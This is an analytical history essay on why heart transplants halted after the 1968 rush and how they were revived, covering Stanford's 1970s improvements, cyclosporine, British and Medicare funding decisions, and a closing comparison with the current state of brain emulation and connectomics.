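A randomized trial assigns patients to treatments by chance and follows everyone from the moment of assignment. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* explains that every later outcome is then attributed to the treatment the patient was assigned. A patient assigned to a transplant who died before a donor was found would count as a death in the transplant group. Random assignment would also tend to spread the hardier patients evenly between the two groups.

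There were probably enough patients for a trial. If 20% of recipients and 5% of patients without transplants would live for six months, a trial would need about 75 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Surgeons performed more than 100 transplants in 1968. But if 10% would live that long without surgery, the trial would need almost 200 people in each group. About 50 teams treated the patients of 1968 and 1969, so most teams would have had to join the trial and follow the same plan.

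Donors were so scarce that some candidates were going to die without a heart whatever the surgeons did. Drawing lots for each heart would not have reduced the number of people who received one, which removes a common objection to a randomized trial. But a draw needs at least two suitable candidates at the same time, and Stanford had only one or two people waiting on an average day, often with different blood groups. Hospitals could not easily share hearts, since a heart could not go without blood for long. The loser of a draw might also receive the next heart a week later, leaving little time to compare the two patients.

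The alternative was to choose half of the patients at random, as each was accepted, to receive only ordinary treatment. That would have made the comparison cleaner, but surgeons would have had to withhold an available heart from a dying person who wanted it. Few patients would have agreed to an even chance of not getting one.

MDedge's *Transplant innovation and ethical challenges* records a panel discussion, held about 40 years after the first transplants, in which the heart specialist James Young said, "I would not have done a randomized trial at that time." His reason was that the patients were nearly dead and no other treatment could help them. He thought trials were appropriate in the present, when surgeons also operate on people well enough to live at home.

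Young's argument is persuasive if doctors can reliably tell who is about to die. When every untreated patient dies within days, a handful of long survivors is enough to show that a treatment works, and a control group would only add deaths. Some of the 1968 patients were certainly that close to death, but the doctors at Stanford also accepted a transplant candidate who then lived almost four years with his own heart. Young's recollection of the results also weakens his case. He thought that perhaps two or three of 102 recipients were still alive in 1970. The true number was higher, but if he had been right, the transplants would have been almost as futile as the treatments they replaced.

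## What stopped the operations

By the summer of 1969, nobody could show whether heart transplants lengthened or shortened life on average, but most surgeons stopped doing them. They may have chosen to stop, run short of patients and donor hearts, or obeyed somebody with the power to forbid the operation. Barnard wanted surgeons to be trusted to decide when to operate, and the halt supports his view only if they chose to stop.

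### The clinical moratorium

Fox and Swazey, who studied the transplant teams during these years, use the term "clinical moratorium" for a suspension of a still-experimental treatment on patients. They also studied an earlier example, surgery on the mitral valve, which lies between the two left chambers of the heart. A few surgeons tried to open narrowed mitral valves in the 1920s but gave up after most of the patients died. Others resumed the operation successfully in the 1940s.

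Swazey, Watkins and Fox returned to the idea in *Assessing the Artificial Heart* (1986), when surgeons began implanting artificial hearts. They thought the first results looked dubious, but very similar to those of many other new treatments when first tried on desperately ill patients. If that is right, early deaths cannot fully explain why doctors suspend one treatment and continue another.

Fox and Swazey divide the time from December 1967 to the autumn of 1970 into four periods. They start with the excitement of 1968, which the press called the "Year of the Transplant". In January 1969 the Montreal Heart Institute suspended its programme. By that spring and summer the initial enthusiasm had cooled, and people in the field admitted to a "guarded outlook". The slowdown continued throughout 1970. Several surgeons publicly predicted a revival in the fourth year, but it did not come.

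Doctors kept asking whether a moratorium had already happened. It was hard to tell because no one had voted or agreed to stop, and a team that had not operated for six months might have given up or might just be waiting for a donor. Ross, for example, had performed three transplants in London by June 1969. He told the Montreal symposium that he intended to continue, both in the laboratory and with patients, but he never transplanted a fourth heart.

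### Montreal suspends its programme

The Montreal Heart Institute did decide to suspend its programme, in January 1969, after operating on nine patients between 31 May and 29 November 1968. The last of them was still alive at the time, but he died in March, 106 days after his operation. By the June symposium all nine were dead.

In the report they gave there, printed in *La transplantation cardiaque*, Pierre Grondin and his colleague Gilles Lepage described two problems they wanted to solve, but they did not explain the suspension.

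Tissue matching was one factor. Among the patients who survived the first few days, all but one of those with at most one mismatched tissue marker lived for more than three months. Patients with two or three mismatches lived for an average of two months, and the only patient with more than three died on the eleventh day. Grondin and Lepage concluded that they should never again accept more than two mismatches, and should preferably accept fewer. Eight patients were weak evidence for this rule, especially as Lower had lost a patient with an excellent match after a week. But a team that adopted the rule would have to turn down donor hearts it would previously have accepted.

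The other problem was heavy steroid treatment, which Grondin and Lepage thought was the main cause of death after rejection. Their longest survivor's bones had become so weak that a vertebra collapsed, which contributed to his death on day 156, when he inhaled his own vomit. They wanted to reduce the steroids much sooner and rely more on antilymphocyte globulin, but they had no test for how well the globulin was working in a patient, and they called it "imperative" to find one.

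These two problems gave the team good medical reasons to stop. The institute may have had other reasons, such as a shortage of beds or money.

One hospital's decision to stop could visibly lower the world total. Montreal had been performing about one and a half transplants a month. The worldwide rate fell from about 12 a month in the second half of 1968 to about five in the first eight months of 1969, so Montreal alone accounts for roughly a fifth of the fall. Cooley's group had done more than twice as many operations as Montreal in 1968. Because a few hospitals did so many of the transplants, a handful of separate decisions could look like a worldwide agreement.

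### Stricter rules for choosing patients

Teams could also slow down without deciding to stop, by becoming more selective. The immunologists working with De Bakey proposed choosing recipients in stages:

- Doctors would first pick patients with a suitable kind of advanced heart disease.
- They would exclude anyone with rare tissue markers, because a matching donor was unlikely to turn up.
- They would exclude patients whose immune systems reacted strongly.
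- They would give the remaining candidates injections of purified horse protein, hoping that their bodies would learn to tolerate it and would not later destroy the horse-derived antilymphocyte globulin.

The third rule could have excluded a lot of people, since the same group had found strong immune reactions in its heart patients.

Hardy also wanted strict rules, partly to protect the operation's reputation. He told the symposium that doctors and the public would judge transplants more and more critically. If surgeons operated only on patients who were clearly dying and had no other treatment left, they could keep what they had gained. Otherwise, he warned, "much can be lost and progress can be seriously retarded."

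These proposals were responses to poor results. Morin wrote in his foreword that most of the transplants had failed because of rejection, and he hoped the setback would encourage research into something like an antibiotic against it. Terence English, the surgeon who later restarted heart transplants in Britain, gives a similar explanation in the British Heart Foundation's *40 years of successful British heart transplants*. Surgeons knew how to do the operation but not how to keep patients alive afterwards, so in most of the world they stopped doing heart transplants.

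### Referrals, donors and money

A surgeon usually depends on cardiologists, the doctors who treat heart disease without surgery, to send suitable patients. If cardiologists stop sending patients, a transplant programme can end even if the surgeon still wants to operate. Some cardiologists were sceptical early on, including the three who called for a moratorium in March 1968.

The clearest evidence of how much power cardiologists had comes from Papworth Hospital near Cambridge, where English tried to start a programme in 1973. *Follow Your Heart* (Park and English, 2023) describes how David Evans, a cardiologist there, rejected heart transplants on moral and religious grounds and criticised them publicly for the rest of his life. His colleague Hugh Fleming also refused to take part. English partly blames the transplant surgeon Roy Calne for this. While English was in Hong Kong, Calne planned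 to operate on a man with gangrene in his feet. English had written in the notes that the man was too ill, Fleming agreed, and the Papworth staff would not assist Calne. A third cardiologist joined in 1977 but left in 1980. English eventually recruited a friend who had emigrated to the United States.

English co-wrote this account, so it gives his side of the quarrels. It still shows that a few unwilling colleagues could hold up a surgeon who was eager to operate. It is weaker evidence about 1969, because by 1973 the cardiologists had seen the results of the rush.

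A shortage of donors is a more plausible cause of the early part of the halt, at least in Britain. Ross told the symposium that six of his patients had died in hospital while waiting for a heart. An embargo on moving donors between hospitals made the shortage worse, and his team responded by studying how to store and transport hearts. His second recipient was in a coma from kidney failure by the time a donor was found, and died two days after surgery without waking.

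But donors had been scarce in 1968 too, and the rush happened anyway. Stanford kept finding donors for most of its candidates. A shortage could leave a small programme without an operation for months, but it is a less likely explanation for why the number of transplants worldwide fell by more than half within a few months, unless donors suddenly became much scarcer almost everywhere.

Money was a problem from the start in Britain, where taxes pay for the National Health Service. A month after Ross's first transplant, a member of Parliament asked the health minister to work out what it had cost. According to Hansard (1968), the record of parliamentary debates, the member had seen a figure of £20,000 and wondered whether the health service should pay for such experiments from its budget. The minister replied that calculating the cost would take disproportionate time and effort.

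In 1969 the planning unit of the British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, argued that a transplant could help only a few desperately ill patients and was no answer to heart disease in general. It did not think an occasional dramatic success should oblige the health service to meet "the disproportionate demands of surgical enthusiasts" for scarce staff and equipment. The unit denied wanting to prohibit or even discourage the operation. But it said Britain spent too little on medicine and medical research compared with other developed countries, so the practical needs of most patients had to come first.

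Parliament heard a friendlier proposal that June. Hansard's *Transplant Surgery* (1969) records a motion that congratulated the medical profession on its recent advances and asked the government for enough resources for further progress, provided that other services did not suffer. The condition resembles the planning unit's argument. A hospital that used its operating theatre and intensive care beds for a heart transplant could not also use them for heart operations that were more likely to work.

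### The newspapers and Life magazine

Ross thought the press had done the most damage to the supply of donors. British newspapers wanted to print the names and private circumstances of donors and recipients, and reporters harassed donors' grieving relatives. He said this made people throughout the country suspicious, so his colleagues also received fewer kidneys and livers. He complained that the newspapers gave no such attention to kidney transplants from dead donors, which took place almost every day. He wanted a code of conduct for transplant surgeons and another for journalists.

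Morin likewise blamed distasteful publicity for the shortage of kidney donors. He noted that newspapers had sometimes described a donor's condition in detail against the family's wishes. Ross and Morin both had reasons to blame journalists, but Park and English also report that heart and kidney donations in Britain fell sharply after Ross's operations.

The press helped to create the 1968 rush by making surgeons famous. Its best-known attack on heart transplants came in September 1971, when Life magazine ran a cover story about what it called their tragic record, with a photograph of a group of recipients who had since died. The article cannot have caused the halt, which was already more than two years old, with only a few hospitals still doing transplants. It may have made a revival harder, because a hospital that wanted to start again now had to explain to donors' families and its own managers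 why its patients would do better.

### Who stopped heart transplants in Britain

Royal Papworth Hospital (2019) reports that Ross's three patients lived for 45, two and 107 days. The last of them died on 31 August 1969. Accounts differ on when a moratorium began. The hospital says that one followed and quotes English calling it "decade-long". The Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery's *Obituary* (2025) of English also describes a moratorium of about a decade, which would mean that it began around 1969. Park and English date it to 1973, as does Schofield, who writes for a heart research charity and calls it an effective ban.

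The later date is better supported, because Park and English say who made the decision and what he did. George Godber, the government's chief medical officer, consulted a group of experts, who reported that heart transplantation was still largely experimental. He worried about its cost, ethics, effectiveness and bad publicity. In 1973 he told the regional health boards to provide no resources for it.

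The two dates probably describe different things. Britain went about ten years without a successful programme, but there is no sign that anyone had forbidden one in the first four. Ross was free to operate after August 1969 and did not. Godber's moratorium stopped other surgeons from starting again.

English thought the decision was understandable. In Transplant and Life's *Sir Terence English*, he recalls that only about 10% of the roughly 160 patients of 1968 to 1970 were alive after two years. He joined Papworth at the end of 1972 and soon afterwards visited Stanford, where he met patients who seemed to be doing very well. He called a meeting in Cambridge to win support for a British programme before he knew about the moratorium.

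The operation was still legal, but Godber had advised the health boards not to pay for it, which in a public health service usually has the same effect as a ban. In February 1977 the government's transplant advisory panel even agreed on conditions under which a hospital could plan a programme. According to Hansard's *Cardiac Transplants*, the hospital had to be a centre for advanced heart surgery and, preferably, for kidney transplants. It also needed good donor hearts, laboratories for immunology and microbiology, and enough staff to keep up its ordinary heart surgery.

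The conditions were much like those of the Board on Medicine in 1968, but the British panel advised the people who controlled the budget.

### How English got round the refusal

During the years of waiting, English trained surgical and intensive care staff from two hospitals, transplanted hearts in pigs, and won a grant to study how long a donor heart would keep. In 1976 the medical royal colleges, which set professional standards for British doctors, accepted that a patient whose brainstem had died was dead. This meant English could plan to remove a donor's heart while it was still beating.

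He presented his plan to the advisory panel in 1978 and thought the response was positive. A few weeks later the chief medical officer refused in writing to fund the Papworth programme and made clear that he also opposed isolated operations.

English then went to Pauline Burnet, who chaired the local health authority. She let him use Papworth's existing staff and facilities for two transplants. If they failed, he would have to raise the money himself or stop. The moratorium had so little legal force that a local official could approve transplants despite it.

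English performed the first operation on 14 January 1979. The patient was Charles McHugh, a 44-year-old with advanced heart disease. While English was at another hospital removing the donor's heart, his anaesthetist telephoned to say that McHugh's own heart had stopped. The staff had revived him but could not tell whether his brain was damaged. English did not want to put a donor's heart into a man who might already be brain-dead, but McHugh had no other chance of survival, so English went ahead. The new heart worked well. McHugh's brain did not recover, and he died of a lung infection 17 days later, still on a ventilator.

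Calne said that English had set British heart transplantation back by five years, and the Department of Health was furious. In February the advisory panel added the condition that a hospital must already have done experimental work on immunology, circulatory support and organ preservation. But the department did not know that English had permission for a second operation.

His second patient was Keith Castle, a 52-year-old builder from London who smoked heavily and had an ulcer and diseased arteries in his legs. Royal Papworth Hospital and the British Heart Foundation date the operation to 18 August, though Park and English give July in one place and August in another. Castle lived for more than five years and became famous. English thought Castle had done more for heart transplantation in its early days than English himself had.

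One success did not end the moratorium immediately. In November the panel again disapproved of transplants outside a planned programme. On 21 February 1980 the chief medical officer told health authorities not to change their policies until they had further advice. He estimated that eight transplants in a year would cost £140,000, or £17,500 each. That was slightly less than the figure mentioned in Parliament in 1968, although prices had more than tripled since then.

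Three weeks later the government changed its position. It now considered the recent British results promising enough to justify more transplants, in planned programmes of at least eight a year (Hansard, 1980). A charity, the National Heart Research Fund, had agreed to pay for English's next six operations, and David Robinson, a local millionaire, later gave £300,000 to cover 1981 and 1982. Regular government funding came only after a study of the costs and benefits. Park and English date this funding to 1983, but Royal Papworth Hospital says it was not secure until 1985.

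### The Wada case in Japan

Japan's halt lasted about 20 years longer than Britain's, mainly because of the donor. On 8 August 1968, Juro Wada transplanted the heart of a 21-year-old man who had nearly drowned into an 18-year-old with heart valve disease. The recipient lived for 83 days. At first the press celebrated the operation, as it had transplants elsewhere.

After the recipient died, critics asked whether the donor could have been saved. Wada's own team had taken part in declaring the donor dead, which the Harvard committee had warned against that same month. Other doctors asked whether the recipient had needed a new heart, since surgeons could have replaced his faulty valves. A group of citizens accused Wada of murder. Prosecutors investigated but dropped the case for lack of evidence.

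Dropping the case left the question of the donor's death open. The public had no finding that Wada had acted properly, and any surgeon who removed a beating heart could still face a murder investigation. In Virginia, by contrast, a jury cleared Lower in the Tucker case, and his programme continued through the 1970s.

Japan passed a transplant law in 1997. It allowed doctors to treat brain death as death for organ donation if the donor had agreed in writing and the family did not object. Japan's next heart transplant took place in February 1999, long after the operation had become routine in other countries. By then the delay was about whether the public trusted surgeons with a dying patient, not about survival rates, and better anti-rejection drugs could not settle that question.

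### Which explanation fits the dates

Official orders came too late to have started the halt. Godber's moratorium dates from 1973, four years after Ross's last transplant, and applied only in Britain. The accusation against Wada affected only one country. The Life article also came too late, and there were as many transplants in 1971 as in 1970.

Poor results fit the timing of the halt much better, once we allow for the time it took to see them. About half of the 1968 patients were still alive in early December, but many of them died over the next few months, while the transplant rate fell sharply. The rate fell again after August 1969, when Blaiberg and Ross's last patient both died.

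A team's own results do not predict well whether it continued doing transplants, though. All three of the University of Michigan's patients were alive in June 1969, but Michigan was not one of the main programmes of the 1970s. Cabrol in Paris continued, although his first patient had lived for only 53 hours. The teams seem to have reacted to the overall results across teams as well as their own.

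The teams at Stanford and Richmond had both done years of laboratory research on the operation. Shumway and Lower had been working on it since the 1950s and had known about rejection in dogs long before they saw it in patients, so the deaths of 1968 gave them less reason to stop. Barnard had done less of this research, but four of his first five patients were alive in June 1969. The average team had performed about three transplants and had ordinary heart surgery to go back to, which made it easy to stop.

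Shortages of donors, money and willing cardiologists probably made some pauses permanent. These shortages mattered most in Britain, where a surgeon needed public money and Ross had patients dying on his waiting list. But Stanford found both patients and donors throughout the halt, so neither had disappeared everywhere.

Professional restraint therefore best explains how the halt began. Most surgeons stopped without anyone forcing them to, which is a point in Barnard's favour. They stopped after about 150 operations. Few teams had written a study plan or paused to review their results along the way, so it is unlikely that many had decided beforehand how many deaths would be too many.

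## What brought heart transplantation back

Many accounts credit cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, with ending the halt. Laffel (1991), in *Heart Transplantation*, writes that widespread enthusiasm returned in 1980, when the drug became available for experimental use. Masarone and colleagues report that one-year survival rose from below 50% to over 80% after cyclosporine was introduced. *A Pioneer of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a history of a Brazilian programme, claims that heart transplants stopped worldwide for 16 years before Brazil resumed them in 1984.

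That last claim is wrong. Stanford alone transplanted hearts into 109 people between January 1968 and August 1976, and its results improved greatly before any heart patient received cyclosporine.

### Stanford in the 1970s

The first row of the table comes from *Cardiac transplantation in man*, Stanford's review of its first three years, and the third from Hunt and colleagues. The other rows come from the team's later reports.

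| Stanford patients | Date of surgery | Alive after one year |
|---|---|---|
| First 29 | January 1968 to January 1971 | 37% |
| First 82 | January 1968 to about the end of 1974 | 48% |
| First 109 | January 1968 to August 1976 | 52% |
| Recent patients only, as of 1976 | not given | 66% |
| 92 patients on cyclosporine | December 1980 to January 1984 | 82% |

The second and third rows understate the progress because they include every patient since 1968. Of the 109 patients, the 80 who came after the first 29 had a one-year survival of about 57%, and the most recent did better. Survival then seems to have levelled off. In 1980, a Stanford surgeon told The Harvard Crimson that 65% of patients survived the first year.

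Stanford had an unusual chance to learn because so few other teams were transplanting hearts. Its surgeons performed 15 of the world's 27 heart transplants in 1974. The programme also had a long-term grant from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. Stanford could try a change on its next dozen patients, whereas the average team of 1968 had stopped after about three.

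One thing Stanford changed was which patients it accepted. Three of its first 29 died within 72 hours because they had severe, permanent high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Long-term heart failure can cause this, and the right side of a donor heart, which is used to low pressure, cannot pump against such high pressure. Doctors can measure the pressure beforehand and turn such patients down. Stanford came to prefer fairly young patients who had only recently become severely disabled, and by 1975 it was taking patients under 55. Some of the gain in survival therefore came from choosing patients who were more likely to survive, which did not help those it turned away.

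Doctors also got a better test for rejection. The electrocardiogram, which they had relied on in 1968, showed rejection only when it was severe. Philip Caves, a Scottish surgeon working at Stanford, introduced a way to sample the heart muscle itself. A doctor passes long, thin forceps through a vein in the neck into the right ventricle and snips off a few tiny pieces. A pathologist then checks them under a microscope for immune cells and damaged muscle. Stanford Medicine's *What happened next* dates the first such biopsy of a transplant patient to 1972, and Caves published the method in 1973.

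The Toronto doctors had no biopsies to guide them when they misjudged two patients' drug doses. With biopsies, doctors could begin treatment before the heart was failing and stop it once the muscle had recovered. By 1975, Stanford could reverse 95% of acute rejection episodes, compared with about 70% in the late 1960s. If each episode is independent, the chance of reversing all three episodes in a patient who has three rises from 34% to 86%. The real improvement was probably smaller, because biopsies also detect mild episodes that doctors would once have missed and that may be easier to reverse.

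The drugs also improved when Stanford began using rabbit antithymocyte globulin, antibodies against the cells that become T cells. *Heart Transplant Rejection* credits it with raising survival. The team also measured how much of the rabbit protein remained in a patient's blood, which gave them a rough idea of how long a dose lasted. Grondin and Lepage had called for this kind of monitoring in 1969.

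Infection was harder to control and caused 56% of the deaths at Stanford up to about 1975. The biopsy helped here too, because doctors could check a feverish patient for rejection before raising the drug doses. But Stanford still depended on steroids, and by 1976 Hunt and colleagues considered the drugs' complications the main barrier to longer survival.

Two other changes concerned the supply of hearts. One was cold storage, which allowed a team to remove a heart at another hospital and bring it back. Before that, surgeons had usually needed the donor and the recipient in the same hospital. Lower and Shumway had reported in 1962 that a dog's heart could work after seven hours without blood, but surgeons still had to show that cold storage was safe for patients. It probably increased the number of operations more than it improved survival after each one. That mattered a great deal to people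 on the waiting list, because of 40 patients whom Stanford had accepted but could not find a heart for, 38 died within six months.

Stanford also gave some patients a second heart. Chronic rejection is slow, so surgeons sometimes had time to find another donor. The 109 patients had received 114 hearts by August 1976, so at most five had a second transplant. Second transplants can therefore explain only a small part of the gain.

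Nobody knows how much each change contributed, because Stanford introduced them over the same few years and did not test them separately. Together they greatly improved both survival and patients' daily lives. Of the 69 people who had survived for more than three months by August 1976, 62 could carry on ordinary activities without heart symptoms.

### The first hospitals to return

Several hospitals began or resumed heart transplants without waiting for cyclosporine, which suggests that the drug did not end the halt. In 1979, the University of Arizona started a programme and English began operating at Papworth. Pittsburgh resumed in June 1980. Griffith, Hardesty and colleagues, who ran the Pittsburgh programme, write that Stanford's improving results influenced them, and that they did not get cyclosporine until early 1981.

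The revival was still small in 1980, when surgeons in the United States were performing about 40 heart transplants a year, mostly at Stanford. A few ambitious hospitals had decided to try again after seeing Stanford's results, but most had not yet done so.

### What cyclosporine added

Cyclosporine came from a search for drugs against fungal infections. In 1969, the Swiss company Sandoz obtained a soil sample from Norway that contained the fungus *Tolypocladium inflatum*. The immunologist Jean-François Borel found in 1972 that a substance from the fungus suppressed lymphocytes but largely spared other dividing cells, according to *Calcineurin inhibitor monitoring in allogeneic hematopoietic cell transplantation*.

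Researchers later worked out how cyclosporine suppresses T cells. When a T cell meets a foreign protein, an enzyme in the cell called calcineurin removes phosphate groups from another protein, NFAT. This activates NFAT, which switches on the gene for interleukin-2, a chemical signal that makes T cells multiply. Cyclosporine binds to a protein called cyclophilin, and together they block calcineurin. NFAT then stays inactive, the cell makes little interleukin-2, and the attack on the graft does not build up. Azathioprine, by contrast, acts on any dividing cell, including the bone marrow cells that produce the body's defences against bacteria.

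Roy Calne published the first results of cyclosporine in kidney transplant patients in 1978. A later European trial randomly assigned people receiving kidneys from dead donors to either cyclosporine or a combination of azathioprine and steroids. *Cyclosporine* reports that 72% of the grafts in the cyclosporine group still worked after a year, compared with 52% in the other group.

The drug's main drawback is that it damages the kidneys. Creatinine, a waste product, builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. In another kidney trial, creatinine levels after 90 days averaged 2.6 milligrams per decilitre in patients on cyclosporine, compared with 2.0 in those on standard treatment. *The First Reciprocal Activities of Chiral Peptide Pharmaceuticals* lists other side effects, including high blood pressure, diabetes, tremors, seizures, excess hair and overgrown gums. By 1984, doctors were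 reporting better results from small doses of cyclosporine combined with azathioprine and prednisone than from high doses of cyclosporine alone.

Stanford began giving cyclosporine to a series of heart patients on 16 December 1980, according to Sarris (1994), in *Cardiac Transplantation*. In Pittsburgh, 16 of the first 21 patients on the drug were alive in April 1982, and they had needed only low doses of steroids. This addressed the problem Hunt and colleagues identified in 1976. Papworth adopted a cyclosporine-based treatment in 1982, and 80% of its next 45 patients lived at least a year, according to Medical Xpress' *The Journal of Heart and Lung Transplantation* (2017).

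At Stanford, the share of patients who died within a year fell from 63% at the start to about 35% before cyclosporine, and then to 18% with it. The earlier changes therefore prevented more deaths per 100 patients (28, compared with 17), but each step cut the death rate by nearly half. Masarone and colleagues put survival before cyclosporine at "below 50%", which fits Stanford's average for its first 82 patients, including the deaths of 1968. Measuring the rise to 82% survival from that average (48%), instead of from the 65% reached before cyclosporine, makes the drug look twice as effective. Even the smaller gain may not all be due to cyclosporine, because nobody randomly assigned these patients to the old or new drugs.

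Cyclosporine is a more likely cause of the expansion that followed. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1983. Surgeons in the United States performed about 719 heart transplants in 1985, seven times as many as in 1982. GAO's *Heart Transplants* (1989), a report by the investigative office of Congress, counted 12 hospitals with programmes in 1983 and 131 in 1988. The Cleveland Clinic, which had performed three transplants in 1968 and then stopped, resumed in 1984. A new hospital could buy cyclosporine, but it would have needed years of practice to get Stanford's results with the older drugs.

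Insurance also helped bring the operation back, as most private insurers were paying for it by 1986. As in 1968, a hospital with an open-heart unit needed little new equipment. This led to a second rush in the 1980s, larger than the first. This time about 80% of patients lived for a year, compared with 19% of those who had surgery in 1968.

### Who decided whether hospitals could start again

The surgeons of 1968 had mostly decided for themselves whether to operate. By 1980, hospital trustees and insurers had much more influence.

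The medical leadership at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston voted almost unanimously to perform six heart transplants a year, but the lay board of trustees refused after ten months of debate. Wall reports in *MGH Prohibits Transplant of Human Hearts* that the trustees thought the operation would take too many resources for too few patients. By one estimate, the hospital would have to give up eight routine operations for each transplant. John Collins, a surgeon at another Boston hospital, explained that transplant patients often spent 10 to 12 weeks in hospital, much of it in intensive care, while the average heart patient spent 48 hours in intensive care. The law also limited the number of intensive care beds, so even a rich hospital could not simply add more.

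By that estimate, six transplants would have displaced 48 operations a year at a hospital that did more than 1,000 open-heart operations. Two transplant surgeons said the effect was smaller. Stuart Jamieson of Stanford said transplants diverted "very little", and Jack Copeland of Arizona said his programme had not had to divert resources at all. Both had experience of running a transplant programme and an interest in defending it. Austen, who had doubted the animal results in 1968 and was now the hospital's chief of surgery, refused to comment.

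The trustees' argument was about fairness to other patients, so better survival alone could not answer it. Massachusetts took a similar view for a while. In January 1984, its commissioner of public health told another Boston hospital that it could not perform New England's first heart transplant. Brigham and Women's Hospital performed it later that year.

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people, had a harder time deciding, as Discoveries in Health Policy's *the forgotten coverage with evidence* (2015) describes. A contractor in California had paid Stanford's claims for several years without officials in the central office reviewing the policy. In November 1979, Medicare agreed to cover transplants at Stanford provisionally. In March 1980, a judge authorized payment for a patient in Arizona. After a further review, Medicare excluded heart transplants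 from June 1980, except for patients whom hospitals had already accepted. It cited a rule against paying for care that is not "reasonable and necessary".

In January 1981 it invited hospitals to join a study instead. Medicare would pay for a limited number of transplants, about 15 over 18 months, if the hospitals supplied data on results and costs. Six centres took part in what became the National Heart Transplantation Study. The researchers analysed 441 recipients from 1968 to June 1983 and examined how hospitals chose patients and what it would cost to expand the operation nationally. Mondale had proposed this kind of outside review about 15 years earlier, and Medicare's funding gave hospitals a reason to take it seriously.

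In 1986, the government reclassified heart transplants as an accepted treatment, and Medicare's final rules followed in April 1987. To qualify, a hospital had to meet these conditions, among others:

- It had performed at least 12 transplants in each of the previous two years, and at least 12 before that.
- At least 73% of its patients had survived for one year.
- At least 65% had survived for two years.

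Medicare's rules were much more precise than the Board on Medicine's 1968 advice, and hospitals that did not meet them lost money. When Medicare proposed the rules, officials expected only ten hospitals to qualify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Strict Rules Proposed for Medicare Compensation in Heart Transplants*. But a survival rule suits a treatment that already works, and Stanford would have failed Medicare's throughout the 1970s, while developing the methods that later allowed other hospitals to pass.

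The rules also came too late to control the second rush. Laffel points out that dozens of hospitals had started programmes before Medicare finished writing the rules. He also found little support for requiring a minimum number of operations. In his study of 2,005 patients at 70 American centres between 1984 and 1986, a centre's total number of transplants did not predict its death rate. But centres got better over their first several operations, and new centres had fewer deaths if their cardiologists or transplant coordinators had worked on transplants before. The government later cited other research that found higher death rates at centres that did few operations.

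Medicare did little to check that hospitals kept meeting the standard. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare-Approved Heart Transplant Centers* (2004) found that 69 of 90 approved centres fell below the original thresholds for survival or number of operations per year at least once between 1987 and 2000. Medicare withdrew approval from none of them. The thresholds applied only when a hospital first sought approval, and officials rarely received later results.

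### Whether the halt cost lives or saved them

The halt spared some patients an operation that would have killed them, but denied others one that would have given them more years of life. Whether the halt did more good than harm depends on how well the teams that stopped would have done if they had continued.

If surgeons had kept up the late-1968 pace of about 12 transplants a month throughout the 1970s, they would have performed roughly 1,000 more operations than they did. At 1968 survival rates, about 190 of those additional patients would have been alive after a year. Judging by the Stanford candidates who never got a heart, perhaps 50 would have been alive without a transplant, a difference of about 140 people. But around 420 would have died within a week of surgery, compared with between 120 and 210 if nobody had operated.

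The operations would also have taken beds and staff. If each transplant displaced eight routine operations, as the Boston estimate suggested, 1,000 transplants would have displaced 8,000. If only one in 50 of those would have saved a life, 160 people would have been lost, more than the gain. The Boston estimate may have been too high, and teams would probably have improved with practice. Still, the calculation suggests that most hospitals did little harm by stopping in 1969, and may have done some good.

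Laffel's finding about new centres strengthens this case. If surgeons learn most from their first several transplants, then when 50 teams treat three patients each, beginners operate on nearly every patient. The halt accidentally concentrated experience by leaving most of the remaining patients to a few teams that were getting better.

The halt is much harder to defend by the late 1970s. About two-thirds of Stanford's recent patients were surviving for at least a year, while almost all candidates who did not receive a heart died within months. If another hospital had matched Stanford's results, roughly 60 more people would have been alive a year later for every 100 transplants it performed. New teams would not have matched Stanford at once, but they could have sent staff to train there. Some of the delay came from caution, and some from officials and trustees weighing transplants against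 other care.

A complete ban would have been worse than the halt. Stanford operated on 201 people before it adopted cyclosporine, and about half of them lived for at least a year. A ban would have denied them that chance and prevented the results that persuaded Pittsburgh to resume transplants and Medicare to consider paying for them.

It might not have delayed the revival for very long, though. Cyclosporine came from a drug company and was shown to work in kidney patients, so it would have reached surgeons anyway. Caves tried his biopsy method on dogs with transplanted hearts, and surgeons could have kept studying heart storage in animals. They would have had more trouble learning from animals which patients to choose, or how to treat infections in people who had been ill for years.

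Heart-lung transplants come close to a test of this. Cooley, C. Walton Lillehei and Barnard each tried one between 1968 and 1971, and no patient lived for more than a few weeks. *Heart-lung transplantation* recounts how Bruce Reitz and his colleagues at Stanford then worked out the operation in monkeys, eventually with cyclosporine, and operated on their first patient in March 1981. Over the next three years, 13 of their 19 patients had successful transplants. A decade without patients had not prevented progress, but Reitz's team worked in a hospital that had been looking after heart recipients for 13 years, and it would not have had that experience under a complete ban on heart transplants.

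## Whether groups would rush to emulate a human brain

Dozens of teams could join the rush of 1968 because open-heart units already had nearly everything a transplant required. A group trying to emulate a human brain today could expect as much fame as the first transplant surgeons, but it would have no method to copy and would need far more money than any hospital spent on transplants.

### How far the science has got

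An emulation needs a connectome, recordings of neural activity and a model that fits both. Researchers do not yet have all three for any animal, even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

The maps have advanced furthest. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest map so far by number of neurons. It covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord and took a decade to make. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons, and the paper says that modelling it "remains out of reach". The other entries in the table come mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

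| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | the whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 (female brain), 166,000 (male brain and nerve cord) | both |
| Larval zebrafish | at least 70,000 | images of the whole brain, with people still correcting the traced neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, 0.2% of the brain |
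| Human | 86 billion | a cubic millimetre with about 16,000 cells, of which people have fully checked 104 neurons |

Recordings are much further behind. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of the zebrafish brain, usually too slowly to capture every firing. Technicians can scan a dead brain for as long as they need, but to record neurons they have to reach them inside a living one. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

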